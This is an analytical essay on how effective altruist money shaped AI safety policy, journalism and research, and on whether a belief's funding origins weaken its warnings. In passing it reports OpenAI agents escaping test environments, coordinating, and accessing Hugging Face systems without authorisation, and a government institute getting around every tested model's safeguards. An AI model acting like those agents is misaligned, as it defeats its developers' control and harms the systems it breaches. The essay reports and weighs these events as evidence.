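The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with AI expertise in congressional offices and think tanks and pays them. In 2022, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows. Tani (2025) recounts in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that Politico described Horizon as "effectively created" by Open Philanthropy. According to Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, staff funded by Open Philanthropy worked in all three Senate offices that then-Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had picked to investigate AI.

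The payments and placements are documented, but the effect on policy is mostly inferred. More than half a dozen sceptical researchers told Politico that the network was skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety. They may well be right, but this is an impression, and offices that accept AI fellows probably already cared about AI. A better test would compare the bills and hearings of offices that had fellows with those of similar offices that did not.

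The funders also claim influence. In 2024, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Berger wrote that policymakers "would have been slower to act" after ChatGPT without Open Philanthropy's grantees. Muehlhauser has credited dozens of people, working for years and mostly behind the scenes, with most of the concrete progress on worst-case risks, arguably including government AI safety institutes and controls on chip exports. Critics and funders agree on this to a surprising extent, but both have a motive to exaggerate, since funders want their grants to have worked and critics want a powerful opponent. Whatever influence there was over the White House did not last, as Trump replaced Biden's wary approach to AI with policies that suited the industry much better.

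### Reporters on fellowships

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, launched in 2022, pays early-career reporters to spend several months in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, Time and The Verge. Open Philanthropy is its largest donor, and the Future of Life Institute has given it between $100,000 and $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. The story mentioned the Future of Life Institute. Tani reported that OpenAI then complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, and that NBC quietly added a disclosure. The complaint was reasonable, because readers should have known of the connection from the start, even if the story was accurate.

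Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, told Tani that the organisation has a strict firewall between donors and fellows and never directs coverage. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company said the fellows answer to the newsrooms' editors. An executive at another outlet that had worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy". Coefficient also denied any part in coverage decisions. Its spokeswoman, Naina Bajekal, used to be executive editor of Time, which has had four Tarbell fellows, so the funder has at least a personal tie to one of the newsrooms. Tani found some of the fellows' scoops newsworthy but thought editors should be warier of reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view.

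A donor's money can increase the number of stories on a subject even when a firewall stops the donor from ordering any of them. The Washington Examiner looked at the work of the 16 fellows in 2025, up from seven the year before, and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. This is hard to interpret without a comparison with other AI reporters at the same outlets. But the examples include deepfakes, models that produce bigoted output, chatbots that might encourage eating disorders, and the energy that data centres use. Most of these are present harms of the kind that AI ethics researchers study, so they give little support to Ahmed's worry that fellows may be laundering an ideology through the news.

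Some groups have started to pay for an audience more directly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the campaign group ControlAI got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million. The money clearly bought attention, but view counts don't show whether the video changed anyone's mind.

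### The extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety launched a one-sentence statement in the New York Times, calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The centre also gathered the signatures, which included Moskovitz's. The effective altruist funder Open Philanthropy had given the centre $4 million the month before and supplied over 90% of its funds, according to Techdirt.

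The signatures are much harder to attribute to effective altruist money. The signatories included hundreds of professors. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google so that he could speak about the risks, signed, as did the congressman Ted Lieu and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. None of these three came out of effective altruism. The heads of the AI companies are weaker examples of independence, because their companies' histories overlap with the movement's. Campos and Schiff note, for instance, that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the company's first investor.

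Weiss-Blatt infers from the funding that a "well-oiled" machine put extinction on the front pages, but the news plays a larger part in her own chronology. She dates the turning point to February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT came out, when a New York Times columnist described how Microsoft's new chatbot had tried to break up his marriage. The funded organisations did not create that moment, but they were in a good position to use it because they had a prepared message and paid staff.

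### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, published in PNAS in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the charge that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then asked how worried they were about various risks. People who had read about catastrophe became more worried about it but stayed just as worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Throughout, participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

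That last finding counts against the view, held by Trump's adviser David Sacks, that donors have manufactured public fear of AI. If the donors spent their billion dollars to make the public afraid of extinction, they have had little success. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Eva Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs.

The experiments do not show how funders or legislators divide their attention. Reading a few headlines is a weak substitute for years of coverage, and a survey respondent can easily worry about two things at once, whereas a Senate committee that spends a morning on biological weapons can't spend the same morning on hiring software. Campos and Schiff offer some evidence that governments still attend to ethics, since their AI strategies very commonly include large sections on it. But much of that success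 came before 2023, and extinction was not yet a political subject then. Judging by what else Coefficient funds, any money it withdrew from AI safety would more likely go to malaria, farm animals or pandemic preparedness than to research on biased algorithms. Some AI ethics groups may still have lost money to AI safety, perhaps from universities or governments that turned to AI safety because others had, but nobody seems to have measured this.

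### Money from the AI companies

Most of the money so far has come from Facebook shares, but much of the future money may come from shares in AI companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new charitable assets. Berger told Smith in September 2026 that if the owners spent a tenth of this each year, as Ransohoff assumed, it would add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

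That figure depends on several assumptions. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* points out that a private foundation has to pay out only 5% a year, which would halve the amount, and that founders and employees might not honour their pledges. AI safety would also get only part of the money, though even a small part of $40 billion could exceed everything the field receives now.

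This has produced a new objection, nearly the opposite of Weiss-Blatt's older suspicion that donors pay people to exaggerate the danger. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of the AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth, which would give the people scrutinising them a reason to be lenient. Her example is Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to help analyse its agents' breach of the developer site Hugging Face. Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and Coefficient's staff have since recommended more than $70 million over two years.

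Redwood is more an example of what might happen than of what has happened, because Coefficient's money still comes mostly from Moskovitz and Tuna. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", though Smith calls it a favourite of Anthropic executives. The OpenAI Foundation is a clearer case because it owns a large stake in OpenAI and also funds work on model safety. If a researcher on one of its grants found a serious problem with OpenAI's models, the finding could reduce the value of that stake.

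Coefficient is encouraging its grantees to expand now, partly so that they can make good use of larger donations later. One of them, the research group Epoch AI, is roughly tripling its capacity. An organisation that has hired on that scale will find it harder to turn down money from an AI company's shareholders when its current grant runs out.

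## Whether the origin of a belief counts against it

Critics say that AI safety has a close community at its core and that effective altruist money built much of it. Many of them conclude that people should trust the field's warnings less. Even if they are right about the community and its funding, whether this conclusion follows depends on how the money could have affected the warnings and on what people rely on when they believe them.

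Judging a belief true or false merely by where it came from is known in philosophy as the genetic fallacy. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that her voters would reject her otherwise. Her motive is poor, but it doesn't make the position wrong. Klement adds that a belief's origin can be evidence that it is true if a reliable process produced it, such as looking at a cat in good light. It is harder to show that an origin is evidence against a belief. A magic eight ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right half the time, so learning that someone consulted one is no evidence that they are wrong. An origin counts against a belief only if the process is "anti-reliable", producing false beliefs much more often than true ones, and Klement thinks such processes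 are rare. To infer from AI safety's funding that AI is safe, a critic would have to show that the funding makes people wrong about AI more often than right.

Most critics make the weaker claim that the warnings deserve less weight, which is easier to defend. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) that a belief's history is irrelevant only if there is very strong independent evidence for it. The tobacco industry later used Nazi Germany's early public smoking ban to argue against bans in other countries, but this argument fails because the evidence that smoking kills is overwhelming. By contrast, there is little reason to believe that spirits spell out messages on a Ouija board once psychologists have explained the messages by tiny unconscious muscle movements. The case for AI catastrophe is somewhere between the two. It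 has much more support than the belief in Ouija board spirits, but nobody has observed such a catastrophe, so the history of the belief is worth examining.

Yudkowsky, who did as much as anyone to start the field of AI safety, largely agrees that a belief's origin matters. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, he asks what could determine whether a belief is reliable, if not its causes. People trust a chess computer's move because they know how the program searches for moves, even though they can't check the search themselves.

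### How a funder can bias honest researchers

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner 2017) describes how funders can bias a field through their choice of whom to fund, without the corruption that people usually worry about. Its example is a disagreement among cardiologists around 1980 about how to test a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. A group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which took years and cost a lot. Others counted irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded the researchers who counted heartbeats. One of the leading researchers had held the same views before the companies paid him, and they had chosen him because of those views. The funded researchers published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their method became standard. A large trial eventually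 found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By then the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Holman and Bruner then built a computer model in which nobody can be corrupted. Twenty simulated researchers choose between two treatments whose true success rates are 50% and 45%. In each round, they each test the treatment they think is better, then update their beliefs using their own results and their colleagues'. Their methods differ, so some overestimate the worse treatment. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method favours that treatment enough. Those researchers then supply more of the evidence everyone else sees. They are also more likely to train newcomers, who inherit their methods.

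Even modest funding made the group less likely to settle on the better treatment. The company had no such effect if all the researchers used the same method, because it could not then select researchers by their method. Holman and Bruner also found that independent funding could make things worse. An independent funder that rewarded productivity gave more money to the researchers whose productivity the company had already raised. Independent funding helped only if the funder ignored the work that the company had paid for.

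Suppose 100 researchers are evenly split over whether a technology is dangerous, and each writes one paper a year. A funder then doubles the output of the 50 who think it is dangerous. They now write 100 of the year's 150 papers, so two-thirds of the papers support their view, although nobody has changed their mind. Someone who judged expert opinion by counting papers would wrongly conclude that most of the researchers think the technology is dangerous.

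AI safety meets the conditions for this kind of funding selection. Its researchers disagree about methods, productive people get hired, and its largest funder mostly supports work on catastrophic risk. But the same mechanism would help a field reach the truth faster if the funder happened to favour the people with the better methods. Funding selection is therefore a good reason not to judge a view by how many researchers or papers support it, but it does not show that the minority is right. The AI companies also select people for their willingness to build the technology, and they do so on a much larger scale. A trial could settle the question about the heart drugs, and industry-funded researchers helped to lead it. No such trial is possible for extinction, so a bias in AI safety could last much longer.

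### What a warning from a biased source is worth

The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes testimony, which deserves little credit when it comes from a liar, from argument, which is as good as its premises and logic no matter who makes it. AI safety offers both. An experiment that outsiders can rerun is an argument, and who paid for it hardly matters once they have rerun it. A senator who can't assess the experiments and trusts an expert's opinion is relying on testimony. Much of the field's technical work falls between the two, since Navaie found no independent replications in a small sample.

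A second example, also with invented numbers, shows how much bias weakens testimony. Suppose 100 of 1,000 technologies are dangerous, so the chance of danger before any warning is 10%. An alarmist who warns about 90% of the dangerous ones and 80% of the safe ones gives 90 correct warnings and 720 false alarms, so a warning raises the chance of danger only to about 11% (90 in 810). A more discriminating expert who warns about 60% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones gives 60 correct warnings and 180 false alarms, so a warning from this expert raises the chance to 25% (60 in 240).

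The alarmist's warning is nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't lower the chance of danger. It would do so only if the alarmist were more likely to warn about a safe technology than a dangerous one, which is Klement's anti-reliable case. The alarmist's silence would be more informative, because it would lower the chance of danger to about 5%.

It would take about ten warnings from people like the alarmist to match one from the better expert, and only if the ten had reached their views independently. People who learned the subject from the same reading lists and work for the same few organisations have not. The claim that AI safety is one community matters most to the argument about trust here, because a hundred signatures from a close-knit group may provide little more evidence than a few.

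### Whether the money discourages dissent

Outsiders would also learn less from warnings if people in the field who had doubts kept quiet. The best-known evidence that they do comes from the existential risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. Their paper "Democratising Risk", published at the end of 2021, criticised the field's dominant "techno-utopian approach" for building contested values into its analysis of risk. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer described publishing the paper as the most emotionally draining work they had done. She wrote that some of its more than 20 reviewers tried to prevent publication, mostly for fear of offending funders, and that senior scholars told the pair privately that people who criticised central figures could lose EA funding, including Open Philanthropy's. She added that she and Kemp did not know whether these fears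 were justified.

Funders responded in the comments. William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, offered to fund critical work, and the head of EA Funds also wanted to fund it. Another grantmaker promised not to hold the paper against its authors or their institutions. Someone writing for Open Philanthropy said that whoever had predicted it would be displeased did not speak for it. Other readers thought the paper was simply weak, because it covered too much and asserted more than it argued. One said that people who consistently make bad arguments should eventually lose their funding. Another replied that funders find it hard to separate bad research from conclusions they dislike.

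The replies are decent evidence that these funders did not intend to retaliate, but they don't show that dissent was safe, because a researcher who expects punishment will keep quiet whether or not it would come. Cremer and Kemp's experience is a single case, and the scholars who warned them remain anonymous. Later, posting as CarlaZoeC, Cremer wrote that people in EA had been kind to her since publication. But she added that MacAskill's team never followed up on the reforms she had proposed to him, and that it was annoying that FTX had to collapse before people gave institutional incentives more priority.

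Cremer called for the movement to break up its big funding bodies. *The EA community does not own its donors' money* objects that such proposals assume the community has a claim to a donor's fortune. That is a fair point about property, but it doesn't address the problem of a field with one dominant funder.

### Evidence from outside the movement

The worry about AI is much older than effective altruism. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who build a machine they can't easily interrupt should be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that people would benefit only if they kept it under control. Effective altruist money cannot have influenced either man, so their warnings show that someone could reach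 the idea without it. The modern warnings are not fully independent of these, however, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky built on Good's argument, and each later person who repeats the idea adds less support for it.

Prominent scientists took up the subject in the early 2010s. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) records that the astrophysicist Martin Rees helped found a Cambridge centre on existential risk in 2012, and that the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published a widely noticed warning with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in 2014. Some of them have ties to the movement's donors. Rees's co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who also co-founded Skype, became one of AI safety's main funders, and Open Philanthropy later supported Russell's centre at Berkeley. Russell gave his warning before that grant, so the money can't explain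 it, though it may have helped him reach more people.

Surveys of AI researchers include many people outside the AI safety community, but EA money has paid for some of the best-known ones. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that Open Philanthropy has funded, surveyed 2,778 authors from leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most respondents did not work on AI safety, so their answers are more independent than one might expect from the funding. But AI Impacts chose the questions, and most of the people it contacted did not reply.

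*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, forecasters with strong track records put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at only 0.38%, while specialists put it at 3%. These estimates were lower than a funder seeking alarming results would have wanted. But the low estimates also call for caution, because both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve.

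The behaviour of AI systems is better evidence than anyone's opinion of them. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped their test environments and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Wang, whose article in the conservative Stanford Review is hostile to effective altruism, puts the number of agents at more than 1,200 and accepts that they worked together to get out. He objects to how campaigners used the breach. OpenAI and Redwood Research, which helped to analyse the breach, have both received EA money, but the disclosure embarrassed OpenAI, and Hugging Face was the victim. The breach is good evidence that agents can do serious things that their developers did not authorise, but much weaker evidence that they could cause extinction.

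Britain's taxpayer-funded AI Security Institute also tests models. By the end of 2025 it had found ways around the safeguards of every model it had tested. It is not completely independent, since Muehlhauser credits people his team supported with helping to create such institutes. That history matters less for a test result than for an opinion, because the companies can check whether the institute's methods for getting around safeguards work on their own models.

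### The same premise, opposite conclusions

Critics who think AI safety's origins discredit it disagree about what should follow. Gebru and Torres make the case from the left in a 2024 paper in First Monday. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements inspired the race to build AGI, that their ideals descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and that talk of "safety" helps AGI's builders escape accountability for harm they are already doing to marginalised people. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead of AGI.

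Their paper also argues that engineers can test a system built for a specific job against that job's requirements, but nobody can say what a system meant to do everything should be tested for. Whether this argument is right doesn't depend on any connection between AGI's enthusiasts and eugenics. The historical argument is more vulnerable to the charge of genetic fallacy, although the history may help explain whose interests the builders overlook. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) contrasts the view of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, that technology is political and dependent on its context with both MIRI's fear of catastrophe and the investor Marc Andreessen's faith in technology as a route to human flourishing.

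In September 2026 the Trump administration used effective altruism's role in AI safety to argue against regulation. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X after several AI company leaders called for slower development. Sacks described groups linked to EA as a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026)quoted a memo, obtained by its reporters, that was circulating in the White House. In it, a political adviser to Trump from outside the White House claimed that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline", named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of its builders, and accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families". Amodei denies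 being a member of the movement.

None of this is relevant to whether AI is dangerous. Someone's concern for shrimp, for example, is not evidence about whether agents can break out of a test environment. Wang's article has more detail but a similar weakness. In July, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Wang traces its organisers to EA through former jobs, donors and even accounts on the EA Forum. These ties are a reason to ask who drafted the letter, but they do not show that the organisers planned the crisis or that the signatories were insincere.

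Effective altruism also has critics on the left who have no sympathy for Trump. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified their oligarchy, and mocks the Trump administration as hostile to both effectiveness and altruism.

Leaders of effective altruist organizations have mostly answered by explaining the movement. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that its ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them. He denied that EA is the same as AI safety and pointed out that global health had received much more money for many years. That is true of the past, but AI safety's share has grown fast. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads the charity platform Giving What We Can,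 thought it was good that the movement had no leader, even if its story sometimes goes untold. Neither answer addresses whether the warnings about AI are sound.

It is less clear who pays for the attacks, if anyone does, than who pays for AI safety. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against strict AI laws. That doesn't show that the fund paid for the September campaign. On the other side, Wang reports that Anthropic is the main funder of Public First, which gives largely to candidates and committees that favour regulation.

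Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describe the attacks as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. They cite the administration's fears of losing ground to China and of a fall in the stock market, which AI shares had driven up. They also cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, though one poll can't show whether the attacks made people more or less worried.

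These interests affect the officials' testimony in the same way that EA funding affects the field's. Sacks is a venture capitalist. If an adviser would call the danger exaggerated whether or not it was real, the public learns little when he does, although his interest doesn't make him wrong either.
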